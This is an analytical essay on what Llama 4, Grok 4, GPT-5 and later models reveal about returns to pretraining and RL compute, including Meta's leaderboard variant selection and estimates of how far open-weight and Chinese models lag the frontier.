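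Maverick's weakness is therefore not evidence about what happens at the largest scales, since Meta trained it with less than a hundredth of the compute used in the largest runs. Meta also wasn't trying to get the most capability out of that compute. It trained Maverick on about 1,300 tokens per active parameter, compared with about 100 for Behemoth. Developers train small models for this long because small models are cheap to run, and Maverick cost as little as a tenth as much to use as GPT-4o. On the ECI it ties with the first version of DeepSeek V3, an ordinary result for a model of its kind. However, Maverick also learned from Behemoth, so more compute went into it than its own training run used, and a stronger teacher model would probably have improved it.

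Behemoth comes closer to a test of scaling, but it used only about 1.4 times as much compute as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. By the MIT study's estimate of compute's effect on scores, that increase would raise a score of 50% to about 53%. Scores vary much more than that between models from the same company, so even if returns to compute had not fallen, an increase of this size would show no improvement more than 40% of the time.

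Meta expected a bigger improvement from Behemoth, because a mixture-of-experts model should get better results than a dense one from the same compute. If Behemoth barely improved on its predecessors, the first place to look for the cause is the new design or the way Meta implemented it.

A shortage of compute doesn't fully explain the failure either. Kaplan gives an upper limit of 10²⁶ FLOP for most of Anthropic's 2026 models, which is only about twice Behemoth's total. A developer with better methods could therefore get far more out of a run not much larger than Meta's.

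### What went wrong

Patel and colleagues give the most detailed account of why Behemoth failed. They blame its attention mechanism, its routing of tokens to experts, its data and the management of the research.

A language model uses attention to relate each token to the ones before it. The computation this takes grows with the square of the text's length, so Meta divided long texts into fixed blocks and, in most layers, limited attention to tokens within the same block. In those layers, the first token of each block had no access to the text before it. Other layers still covered the whole text, but Patel and colleagues think there were too few of them. A reasoning model writes out long chains of steps, and it can lose track of earlier steps when a chain crosses from one block into the next. Patel and colleagues believe Meta lacked the tests that would have revealed this.

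The routing problem is how a mixture-of-experts model should divide tokens among its experts. Usually each token goes to the few experts that suit it best, but some experts then get too many tokens and others too few, which slows training. Meta began by having each expert pick the tokens it suits best, so that every expert got the same amount of work. This is efficient in training, when an expert may choose from more than 100,000 tokens at once. But a model in use writes one token at a time, which leaves the experts almost nothing to choose from. Meta switched to the usual method partway through the run, and the result was worse than if it had used that method from the start.

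Meta also switched its data during the run from public collections of web pages to pages gathered by its own crawler. The team had trouble cleaning the new data and removing duplicates, having never tried its process at that scale. Groups within the project pursued competing research directions with nobody to choose between them, and some design choices went into the final model without being properly tested on smaller ones.

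SemiAnalysis doesn't name its sources, and a list of mistakes drawn up after a failure is easy to over-interpret. Large training runs nearly always include mistakes. Patel and colleagues describe how OpenAI discovered, while working on GPT-4.5, that some of its private test data had been copied from public code, so the model was reciting memorised answers. GPT-4.5's pretraining was still excellent. If Behemoth had turned out well, few people would have asked about its data crawler. The change of routing is stronger evidence than the rest because it involves a specific loss of performance at a specific point in the run.

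Other reporting broadly agrees. The Wall Street Journal's sources described training difficulties and frustration among Meta's leaders with the Llama 4 team, according to PYMNTS. LeCun blamed pressure from Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, to develop AI too fast (Windows Central). LeCun was leaving to start his own company and had reasons to criticise Meta, but haste would help explain why untested designs went into the model. The MIT study's low estimate of Meta's efficiency is consistent with this, and it is separate evidence because it is based on models older than Llama 4.

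In May 2025, when little was known except the delay, it was reasonable to become slightly more confident that returns to scale were falling. SemiAnalysis's July account should have reversed most of that shift. In the earlier worked example, a forecaster who is 90% sure that the developer botched its run should go from 30% to about 33% confident that returns are falling.

### The leaderboard score

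For a few days in April 2025, Llama 4 looked like a success. Meta reported that its Maverick model had scored 1417 on LMArena, a leaderboard where members of the public vote for the better of two anonymous answers. That score put it in second place. If it had been a fair measure of general ability, a model trained with less than 1% of the largest runs' compute would have beaten almost all of them, and forecasters would have had to conclude that compute efficiency had improved sharply.

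The score belonged to a different model from the one people could download, which ranked 32nd. Meta's announcement described the higher-scoring model as an "experimental chat version", and its answers were long, heavily formatted and full of emoji. In a statement that Willison reproduced, LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised this version to please human voters. The experimental version fell only to fifth in LMArena's ranking that adjusts for length and formatting. Either length and formatting explain only part of its advantage, or the adjustment does not fully remove their effect.

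*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) identified 27 private Meta variants on the main leaderboard in the run-up to Llama 4, another 16 on the image leaderboard, and ten private Google models. The researchers found them by asking anonymous models on the site who had made them. A company could test many variants and publish only the best score. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, a smaller competitor, and began the study after their own model seemed to appear in too few comparisons.

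Picking the best of many scores inflates the result even if all the variants are identical, because each score includes some luck. On LMArena's scale, a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one of winning a vote. After n votes between evenly matched models, the standard error of a score is about 347/√n, or 6.3 points after 3,000 votes. Singh and colleagues estimate how far the best of N identical variants will exceed their true score as

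expected excess = σ × √(2 ln N)

where σ is the standard error. For 50 variants this gives about 18 points. The formula is an upper bound, however. The best of 50 draws from a bell curve is on average 2.25 standard errors above the mean, which comes to 14 points. The company that runs the leaderboard, now called Arena, got about 11 in its own simulation. A 14-point advantage wins only 52% of votes, and it fades as new votes come in.

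The effect is larger when the variants differ in quality. If their true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, as in an example from Singh and colleagues, the highest-scoring of 27 variants, the number Meta tested, would score about 42 points above the average one. Only about 4 of those points would be luck. The other 38 would be a real advantage with voters and would persist.

The two sides disagree about whether that larger part is a distortion. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note by the leaderboard's operators, objects that the study's assumed spread between variants was arbitrary and that helping a company find its best model is part of a benchmark's purpose. The statistical objection is right. One summary in *The Leaderboard Illusion* still gives a gain of 100 points from ten variants, while the paper's main simulation gives about 50 from twenty.

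But Arena's defence works only if a company releases the variant it selected, and Meta released a different one. The defence also assumes that pleasing voters is a good sign of ability. Singh and colleagues tested this by training a model with different shares of leaderboard data. When they raised the share from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, an automated test designed to resemble the leaderboard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Its score on a general knowledge test hardly changed, from 66.5% to 65.9%. Arena replied that an AI judge isn't the same as its human voters. The experiment still shows that a developer can make large gains on one style of test without making its model more knowledgeable.

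The problem went beyond one leaderboard. LeCun said the team had used "different models for different benchmarks to give better results", according to Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*. If so, no single model achieved all the published scores. Al-Dahle had denied in April that Meta trained on test questions, but that is a separate accusation, so both statements may be true.

The inflated scores also made the later disappointment worse. People who had expected the model to rank second in the world saw a collapse when independent testers placed it near GPT-4o. Some of the shock that commentators took as a sign of a slowdown in AI came from the gap between the performance Meta claimed and what its model could do.

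### Meta's second attempt

LeCun said in the same interview that Zuckerberg lost confidence in the people behind Llama 4 and sidelined the whole generative AI organisation (The Decoder). Meta bought 49% of the data company Scale AI, put its founder, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new lab, and offered leading researchers pay packages of around $200 million over four years.

The lab released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), the team had spent nine months rebuilding its pretraining methods and could now match Maverick with less than a tenth of the compute. The team improved architecture, optimisation and data selection, and SemiAnalysis had found mistakes in two of those areas. Meta also adopted what it calls a scaling ladder, in which it must validate its approach on each generation of models before training a larger one (Fortune,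 2026). Patel and colleagues had previously described a lack of such validation.

The tenfold figure probably overstates how much of Llama 4's trouble was bad engineering. Meta calculated it by extrapolating from a series of small models, and had a strong incentive to make its new team look good. A year of ordinary progress across the field would account for some of the gain. Maverick is also an easy model to beat on this measure, because Meta trained it for so long relative to its size. A larger model with less training could have reached the same level with less compute, even using the old methods.

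Outside tests confirm a substantial recovery. Muse Spark came fourth on the Artificial Analysis index (*Life After Llama*), and the testers judged that Meta had closed the gap to the frontier in a single release. The model was weaker on practical work, scoring 1,427 on GDPval-AA, a test of professional tasks, compared with 1,676 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 (The Decoder). On the ECI, Maverick was about 13 points below the trend line for reasoning models, while Muse Spark 1.2, from August 2026, was about 9 points below it.

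Meta released Muse Wonder in October and described it as the next step on the ladder (*Muse Wonder*, 2026). It is the weaker of two models released together, so comparing its Artificial Analysis score of 44 in November with the 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 overstates how far behind Meta is. The stronger model, Muse Wonder Full, scored 56 in October, level with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and two points below Claude Opus 5.5, the leader at the time (Chen (2026), in *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI*). Claude Fable 5.2 reopened the gap within a month.

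The recovery is good evidence that Llama 4 failed for reasons particular to Meta. People who blamed poor execution could have predicted that the company would do much better with new staff and methods, and it did. If the whole industry had been reaching the limits of scaling in the spring of 2025, Meta would probably have struggled to catch up with anyone, and the leading developers would probably have stalled too.

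Muse Spark is much weaker evidence about pretraining. It is a reasoning model trained with large-scale RL, and Meta has not disclosed its size or training data, so outsiders can't calculate its training compute as they did for Behemoth. Meta may have recovered by using RL and better data while the returns from simply enlarging a model continued to fall. To learn whether those returns had fallen, a forecaster would need a competent run that used several times the compute of its predecessor and otherwise the same method. Behemoth did not meet those conditions.

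## Did Grok 4 show that more reinforcement learning had stopped paying?

Grok 4 seemed to come much closer to those conditions. xAI appears to have kept the pretrained model behind Grok 3 and used ten times as much RL compute. If so, the difference between the two models shows roughly how much the extra RL helped, at least as xAI carried it out.

### What did xAI scale up?

At Grok 4's launch on 9 July 2025, xAI showed a chart in which the model's RL compute was ten times that of Grok 3's reasoning version and about equal to the compute used for pretraining. No company had publicly claimed RL on that scale before. But the vertical axis had no labels, and Lambert advised against treating the chart as precise.

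Outsiders also had to infer that Grok 3 and Grok 4 share their pretraining. The chart shows the same amount of pretraining for both, and xAI charged the same prices for both. Musk had planned to call the new model Grok 3.5 until shortly before the release, which fits an upgrade to Grok 3 better than a model built from scratch.

It's also unclear what the chart measures, because "compute" can mean chip time or arithmetic operations. In pretraining, a chip processes many tokens of existing text in parallel. During RL, the chips do much less arithmetic per hour because the model writes its own attempts one token at a time, often 10,000 to 50,000 tokens per attempt. Prices give a rough idea of the difference, since xAI charged five times as much for a token Grok 4 wrote as for one it read. If xAI spent equal chip time on both stages, and RL was a fifth as efficient, RL used only about 6 × 10²⁵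 FLOP, against roughly 3 × 10²⁶ for pretraining.

Grok 4's total training compute was about 80% higher than Grok 3's if the chart shows operations, but less than 20% higher if it shows chip time. xAI increased RL tenfold, but the total rose much less because RL had been a small part of training.

### How good was Grok 4?

Grok 4 achieved record benchmark scores and reached 16% on ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor to ARC-AGI. Its performance in everyday use was uneven. When Lambert asked for a ranking of railway stations by their distance from a McDonald's, Grok 4 gave up, while o3 attempted a plausible answer. But Grok 4 compiled a better index of Lambert's articles than OpenAI's research tool did.

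METR's time horizon estimates were also mixed. Grok 4's 50% horizon was 109 minutes, compared with 94 for o3, but the lead means little because the intervals overlap heavily (48 to 235 minutes for Grok 4 and 48 to 165 for o3). At 80% success, o3 was ahead, with 20 minutes to Grok 4's 15.

METR's fitted curve has only two parameters, so these two horizons determine it. The curves show o3 as more reliable than Grok 4 on tasks that take people less than about an hour, and less reliable on longer ones. Grok 4 failed some tasks that take a person a few seconds or minutes. Such failures sharply lower the 80% horizon, and they may reflect poor tuning more than a lack of ability.

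METR has since revised its estimates, but not Grok 4's. On the larger task set it adopted in January 2026, its estimate for o3 rose to 121 minutes. Comparing that with Grok 4's old figure would make Grok 4 wrongly appear to have been behind o3. METR's statistical correction in March is another reason not to mix old and new figures.

The return on xAI's extra RL is Grok 4's improvement over Grok 3. People who called Grok 4 disappointing were mostly comparing it with o3, which shows how xAI stood against OpenAI instead. On the ECI, Grok 4 closed nearly all of Grok 3's five-point gap to the leader. At the reasoning-era pace of 14 points a year, five points is about four months of frontier progress, and xAI made the gain in about five months. The extra RL therefore probably improved the model, though xAI may have paid a great deal for an ordinary improvement.

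### The arguments of July 2025

At the start of 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, thought that progress might accelerate sharply, because companies were spending so little on RL that they could increase it many times over and had only begun to apply it to long programming tasks. By July, Greenblatt was less confident, mainly because of the leading developers' models. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 had fallen somewhat short of what a sharp acceleration implied, and OpenAI had released nothing much better than o3 at programming.

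Grok 4 shifted Greenblatt's view only "a bit" further in the same direction, because xAI might have done a bad job. Perhaps it hadn't really scaled reinforcement learning (RL) up to the level of pretraining, in which case nobody had yet tested RL at that scale. It might also have used poor environments. An RL environment is a task together with the software that lets the model act and then checks the result. If the tasks are too easy or the checks too lax, extra compute teaches the model little of use. xAI's algorithms might also have been worse than its rivals'.

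Other observers blamed the hardware. Unofficial estimates put Grok 4 at 2.4 to 3 trillion parameters, which take up 2.4 to 3 terabytes at one byte each. A server with eight Nvidia H200 chips has only 1.1 terabytes of fast memory, so xAI would have had to split the model across at least three servers, and the model would have generated each attempt more slowly. Nvidia's newer racks link 72 chips and hold 13 terabytes, but xAI probably hadn't had enough of them for long enough. On this view, the benefits of large-scale RL would become clear only in 2026, once companies had large numbers of the new racks.

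The hardware argument is specific enough to check, and it explains why a large expense could produce a modest gain. But it doesn't show that better machines would have produced a large gain. If the chart showed operations, xAI did the full amount of RL, however long the chips took.

The evidence for diminishing returns was weaker. One version of the argument combined Grok 4 with two supposed plateaus in METR's data, the slow growth between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and the rise in the time horizon of DeepSeek's models from 18 to 31 minutes between December 2024 and May 2025. But although DeepSeek was well behind the leaders, its figures imply a doubling time of about six and a half months, slightly shorter than the seven months that METR had found for the frontier since 2019.

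Lambert denied that RL was saturating, pointing to how quickly new releases and record scores were arriving. That was a fair description of the field, though Grok 4's own records are weaker evidence if xAI tuned the model for the tests. Grok 4's results alone weren't enough to tell which of the many possible explanations was right. Both Greenblatt and people who saw diminishing returns were waiting for OpenAI's next model.

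### GPT-5 as a test

A few weeks before GPT-5 came out, Greenblatt forecast that its 50% horizon would be 2.75 hours. The horizon for o3 was about 1.5 hours. Horizons had recently been doubling every four months, and GPT-5 was due about four months after o3, so the trend implied 3 hours. Greenblatt reduced this slightly because of unenthusiastic early reports, the weak result for Claude Opus 4 and doubts about how well METR's tasks measured long horizons.

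Greenblatt also said in advance that a horizon of more than six hours, two doublings above o3, would revive the case for very fast progress, and that a result below the trend would be strong evidence against the idea that RL on programming tasks was about to speed up progress. Greenblatt warned that small shortfalls would be hard to detect, since METR can barely distinguish a two-hour horizon from a three-hour one.

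METR estimated GPT-5's time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes. Excluding failures that METR considered spurious raised the estimate to 2 hours 41 minutes, almost exactly what Greenblatt had forecast. The interval around the main estimate ran from 1 hour 8 minutes to 4 hours 41 minutes, which includes the forecast but not six hours. The result therefore ruled out the dramatic jump, but it couldn't show whether progress was on the recent trend or a little below it.

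METR's later revision improved the forecast's record. The table gives horizons in minutes, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Model | Original tasks | Revised tasks, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| Grok 4 | 109 (48–235) | Not re-estimated |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| GPT-5 relative to o3 | 1.47 times | 1.77 times |

Greenblatt had forecast that GPT-5's horizon would be 1.83 times o3's. On the original tasks, GPT-5 fell clearly short of that and was on the old trend, in which the horizon doubled every seven months. On the revised tasks, it was very close to the forecast, and the implied doubling time from o3 to GPT-5 falls from about 204 days to 137. Comparing the two models therefore suggests a return to the old pace on the original tasks, but a continuation of the faster one on the revised tasks.

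### How Greenblatt revised the forecast

In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Greenblatt lowered the probability that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%. The probability for the start of 2033 fell only from 50% to 45%. Greenblatt explained that the fast scenario would have meant a horizon of about eight hours by GPT-5's release. Progress in 2025 had been somewhat faster than the historical average, but much of the extra speed could have come from a single jump when o3 appeared.

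The estimate for 2029 depends on several steps. Greenblatt's milestone was an AI that completes month-long tasks 80% of the time. To reach it by the start of 2028, the length of tasks that AI can complete this reliably would have to double every 96 days. Greenblatt expected it to double every 170 days, and gave AI a 25% chance of reaching the milestone by the start of 2028. Fully automating research engineering would probably take more than another year after that, and automating the rest of AI research would take another three to 18 months.

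A fall from 25% to 15% corresponds to a likelihood ratio of a little under two against the early date. That ratio reflects everything Greenblatt had learned in 2025, of which Grok 4 was only a small part. Greenblatt also counted the year's steady progress as evidence against an imminent plateau. The results had made an explosive scenario less likely, but they did not make it likely that RL had stopped working.

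GPT-5 could provide stronger evidence about RL than Grok 4 because OpenAI had the longest record with reasoning models. If mid-2025 methods could produce a huge jump through RL on programming tasks, OpenAI was among the companies most likely to achieve it. xAI's failure to produce one had several plausible explanations that didn't apply to OpenAI. A huge jump by OpenAI would also have advanced the frontier, whatever caused it.

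Still, even though GPT-5 came from a leading developer, it was a poor measure of the return on each unit of RL compute, but a good test of whether progress was about to accelerate. OpenAI didn't disclose how much RL it had used. A reader of the Redwood Research post also objected that OpenAI might have designed GPT-5 to be cheap to run, to put pressure on competitors' prices, and kept developing better models in private.

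### Could better training environments rescue the fast scenario?

Some people responded that the whole industry had scaled up RL badly, increasing the compute without having good environments, and that the real scale-up was still to come. Greenblatt had accepted this kind of excuse for xAI, but argued in Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025) against extending it to every company.

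Greenblatt mainly argued that better environments had already been driving progress in late 2024 and 2025. A steady trend is the sum of many improvements, each of which looks like a breakthrough to the people working on it. Developers need a supply of promising ideas just to stay on the trend, so one more promising idea is no reason to expect faster progress.

The same goes for botched runs. Companies get only a few attempts at their largest scale, often on new machines, and by the time they have learned to train well at one scale, they are moving to the next. Greenblatt thought fixing such mistakes was unlikely to increase effective compute more than fourfold, or about half a year of progress. A company losing more than that could train at a quarter of the scale until it had solved its problems.

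Poor environments can explain weak results at a single company such as xAI, which may be worse than average at building them. They can't explain weak results across the whole industry, because the industry's average level of error is already part of the trend. This argument would fail only if companies had recently become much more careless, or had neglected environments that offered far better returns than their other projects. Greenblatt saw little public evidence of either.

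### Ord's argument about cost

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, soon used the Grok 4 chart in another argument, which didn't depend on how good the model was. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), he argued that companies were running out of cheap ways to scale up RL. He began with the charts that OpenAI had published for o1, which show scores on a mathematics competition rising with both the compute used for RL in training and the compute used for inference, meaning the model's thinking when it answers.

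On those charts, 100 times as much inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%. The same increase in RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. The same gain therefore took about twice as many orders of magnitude of RL compute, or 10,000 times as much to go from 20% to 80%. Ord checked this against a chart for o3, where 10,000 times as much RL compute raised the score from about 26% to 88%. As a rule of thumb, increasing RL compute tenfold raised the score about as much as tripling inference compute.

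This was still well worth doing while RL was a tiny part of training. If pretraining uses 1 unit of compute and RL uses 0.01, ten times as much RL raises the total from 1.01 to 1.1, an increase of 9%. Once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, ten times as much RL raises the total from 2 to 11, which is 5.5 times as much. Ord took the Grok 4 chart as a sign that xAI had reached this point, and thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably not far from it.

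Ord then estimated that a leap like the one from each GPT model to the next, between GPT-1 and GPT-4, would take a million times as much RL compute. A company already at Grok 4's level would need about a million times as much total training compute, which is out of reach. Ord expected that one more tenfold increase in RL might improve on GPT-5, but that further gains would then have to come mainly from letting models think for longer, which companies pay for every time someone uses the model.

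One reply was that a chart without numbers shows only that xAI used more RL than before. That is a good reason not to read exact ratios from the chart, but Ord needed only the rough equality of two bars. Confusing chip time with operations also matters little here, because companies pay for chip time. xAI's possible incompetence matters less too, since Ord relied on how much the company had spent, not on the results.

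The estimate of RL's efficiency is easier to dispute. Ord derived it from one company's charts, and the main ones covered a single kind of mathematics test. Comparisons between released models mix the effects of RL with those of changes to the pretrained model and the test settings. Critics also pointed out that a developer can have a model think at length, keep the answers that pass a check, and train the next model to produce them more directly. The compute needed to reach such answers then falls over time.

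The biggest weakness, which became clearer later, is that Ord's curves describe what happens when a company adds compute to the methods of 2024 and 2025, while developers also change the methods. GPT-5 set the ECI frontier at 150 in August 2025 and Claude Fable 5 raised it to 162.5 in June 2026, a pace of about 15 points a year. That fits Kaplan's account of progress driven mainly by algorithms. Ord may still have been right that brute-force scaling of RL was becoming uneconomic, but the slowdown people expected to follow had not appeared by the summer of 2026.

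### What a controlled experiment can add

Three months after Grok 4, researchers at Meta and several universities published much better evidence in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025). Meta was further behind the frontier than xAI at the time, but the researchers varied the ingredients of RL training and measured the effect of each, rather than releasing a product and leaving outsiders to guess how it was made. Their experiments used more than 400,000 GPU-hours in total (a GPU-hour is one chip working for one hour).

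They found that a model's score during RL follows an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M / C)^B)

Here C is the RL compute so far, R₀ is the score before RL and A is the ceiling that the score approaches. M is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B controls how steeply the score rises. Some design choices changed the ceiling, while others, such as the order of the training problems, mainly changed how quickly the model approached it.

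Outsiders couldn't make this distinction for Grok 4, because two results from one company can fit very different curves. Suppose a model starts from zero, scores 40% after some amount of RL, and reaches 50% after ten times as much. A curve with a ceiling of 55% fits both scores, and so does one with a ceiling of 90% and a gentler slope. A further tenfold increase would raise the score to about 54% on the first curve and 60% on the second. Another would raise it to about 55% and 68%.

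The curve is much easier to identify with many measurements from a single run. The researchers trained a model of 8 billion parameters for 100,000 GPU-hours, fitted the curve to the first half of the run and accurately predicted the second half. They also applied their recipe to Llama 4 Scout, which reached a higher ceiling than the smaller model. A trailing developer can produce strong evidence about a method when it reports what it changed and checks its predictions.

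The study partly supports both sides of the Grok 4 argument. RL on a fixed model with a fixed set of problems has diminishing returns, since every curve has a ceiling. But a company can raise the ceiling with a better recipe or a larger model, so a flattening curve at one company may be weak evidence about others. The experiments were also small by commercial standards: xAI's cluster of 200,000 chips could supply 100,000 GPU-hours in half an hour. The main tests used mathematics problems similar to those in training. Curves fitted under these conditions may not hold for month-long runs on programming tasks.

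### xAI's decline

xAI did not keep its place near the frontier. By early 2026, Musk admitted that Grok was behind Google, Anthropic and OpenAI at programming, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk admits xAI "was not built right first time around"*. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, acquired xAI in February. By the end of March, all eleven people who had founded xAI with Musk had reportedly left, including Manuel Kroiss, who led pretraining (The Next Web's *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk's AI company* (2026)). Musk wrote that the company "was not built right first time around" and was rebuilding from its foundations, as Fortune (2026) reported.

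This seems to support those who blamed xAI for Grok 4's modest gains, but the troubles of 2026 are only weak evidence about a training run in 2025. Musk was explaining a reorganisation and the loss of senior staff, so he had a motive to fault the previous set-up. The people who left had also built a model that tied with o3, and a company can do competent work one year and struggle the next.

### Grok 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7

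xAI, by then called SpaceXAI, recovered quickly. Grok 4.5, released on 8 July 2026, placed fourth with a score of 54, up 16 points from Grok 4.3, according to Artificial Analysis' *SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 scores 54 to place fourth* (2026). Grok 4.6 followed on 12 August and scored 61, level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

Grok 4's score from 2025 can't be compared directly with those of later models because Artificial Analysis keeps changing its index. A new version in January 2026 made the tests harder and lowered the best scores from 73 to about 50, as VentureBeat reported. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave more weight to tasks in which a model acts as an agent. In August, a smaller update to the grading raised most scores slightly (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The table therefore compares each Grok model with the leader on the same version of the index.

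| Model | Index version | Score | Leader's score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 4.1 (June 2026) | 38 | 60 | 22 |
| Grok 4.5 | 4.1 (June 2026) | 54 | 60 | 6 |
| Grok 4.5 | 4.1.1 (August 2026) | 56 | 63 | 7 |
| Grok 4.6 | 4.1.1 (August 2026) | 61 | 63 | 2 |

Grok 4.6 improved on Grok 4.5 by 5 points, not the 7 that the launch scores suggest. Even so, the company cut its gap to the leader from 22 points to 2 over about five weeks of releases.

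The ECI results are less favorable to xAI. Grok 4.6 scores about nine points higher than Grok 4, which came out thirteen months earlier, but it is six points behind the best public model. Grok 4 was nearly level with the best model of its time, even though people called it a disappointment. xAI has recovered impressively from its position in early 2026, but it was arguably closer to the frontier with Grok 4.

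SpaceXAI's position relative to other companies also changed quickly. In early September, Artificial Analysis doubled the weight of private tests, which developers can't easily prepare for, to 40% of its index. SpaceXAI then ranked fourth, behind Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta (Artificial Analysis (2026)). New models from those companies also contributed to the drop, so the drop doesn't show that xAI had tuned Grok 4.6 for public tests.

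Musk had predicted that Grok 4.7 would "exceed all current models" (Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026)), but it did not when it came out on 21 September. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) reports that it scored higher than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on three of seven tests and lower on four. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of computing tasks that take several hours, Grok 4.7 scored 38.0%, compared with 20.3% for Grok 4.6 and 57.9% for Fable 5.1. The company ran Grok 4.7 at a higher effort setting than Grok 4.6 on most of the tests, which probably accounts for some of the improvement over Grok 4.6.

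Grok 4.7 had a longer reinforcement learning (RL) run than its predecessor, on harder tasks that emphasised problems that take many hours. The decision to invest in more RL in 2026 suggests that it had not stopped producing worthwhile gains in 2025. But the model also had a new and larger pretrained base, so we can't tell from its scores how much of the gain came from RL.

Grok 4.5 is also a poor repeat of the Grok 4 experiment, because xAI had changed its model, its people and probably its data before it caught up. Musk put Grok 4.5 at 1.5 trillion parameters, three times the size of its predecessor but well below the unofficial estimates for Grok 4. Artificial Analysis credited Cursor, the maker of a popular programming tool, alongside SpaceXAI, and xAI had hired two senior Cursor executives in the spring. Cursor's involvement probably brought new expertise and training data for programming.

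Of the interpretations from July 2025, Greenblatt's small update has held up best. The claim that more RL had stopped improving models looks wrong, mainly because OpenAI and Anthropic kept improving models that rely heavily on it. xAI's recovery is also slight evidence against it, because it shows that the company's position in early 2026 was not a limit of the technology. The specific excuses for Grok 4 remain unproven. xAI has never published the RL compute behind the chart, and outsiders cannot tell whether its environments, algorithms or hardware held the model back, or whether ten times as much RL could produce only a five-point gain in 2025.

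## How far behind are the followers, and what does the lag measure?

Whether a trailing developer's new model counts as a disappointment depends on how far behind the developer already was. Forecasters express that distance as a gap or a lag. The gap is how many points the follower scores below the leader on a given date. The lag is how many months after the leader the follower reaches the same level of ability.

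Estimates of the lag vary widely, even for the same model. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. The next day, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model had beaten Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of front-end coding. As scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* pointed out, GPT-5.6 Sol was a week old and Fable 5 about five weeks old, so the lag on those tests was weeks at most. Within another week, British and American government testers found Kimi K3 far behind the best American models at hacking.

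### The main estimates

In October 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the frontier by an average of 3.5 months since 2023, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The average gap was 7 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). At times there was no gap. For example, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024. For January to May 2026, Epoch AI put the average lag at four months and the average gap at 8 points.

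A separate Epoch AI comparison found that the best Chinese models trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and December 2025. The lag ranged from four months to 14, the time it took a Chinese model to surpass GPT-4. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, so the two comparisons cover many of the same models.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and found it about as capable as GPT-5, then eight months old. DeepSeek's own results suggested a lag of only two months. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) placed that model, released in June, level with GPT-5.2 from the previous December, a lag of about six months.

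SemiAnalysis divides the history of language models into three eras: early scaling, reasoning and agents. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) chose different benchmarks for each era and measured how long open models took to match that era's first leading closed model. In the reasoning era, they took 8.5 months. In the agentic era, they took 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5 and six months to match GPT-5.2.

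In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity, where GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model. The UK's AI Security Institute had estimated four to seven months in July, according to its *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

| Comparison | Date of estimate | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight and closed models, ECI | October 2025 | 3.5 months |
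| Open-weight and closed models, ECI | May 2026 | 4 months |
| Chinese and American models, ECI | Data to December 2025 | 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, US government tests | May 2026 | 8 months |
| GLM-5.2, US government tests | July 2026 | 6 months |
| Open models and the first closed models of the agentic era | August 2026 | 4.8 to 6 months |
| Open-weight and closed models, cybersecurity (UK estimate) | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
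| Open-weight and closed models, cybersecurity (Epoch AI) | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The joint test of Kimi K3 by UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found large gaps but did not estimate a lag in months. On ExploitBench, a model tries to turn known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with an average of 76.2% for the top American models, according to Shen (2026), *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. The strongest models managed to run arbitrary code on about 20 of the 41 tasks, and Kimi K3 on none. On the ECI, by contrast, Kimi K3 was 5.2 points behind Fable 5, or about four and a half months at the frontier's recent pace. A single figure for a follower's lag therefore averages over abilities in which the follower may be nearly level with the frontier or far behind it.

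### Why 8 points became four months

Epoch AI's two figures for early 2026 don't seem to fit together. The frontier has been rising by about 14 points a year, so a gap of 8 points should correspond to a lag of

8 / 14 × 12 ≈ 6.9 months

and not four. Epoch AI also compares the 8 points to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

Most of the discrepancy comes from the definition of catching up. For each day, Epoch AI takes the best open-weight model and finds the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. It randomly resamples the benchmark results many times, re-estimates every model's score each time, and counts an open-weight model as having caught up with a leader if it scores higher in at least 5% of the resamples. A model that is probably worse can therefore count as level. When Epoch AI instead required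 the open-weight model's central estimate to be higher than the leader's, the average lag rose from four months to six.

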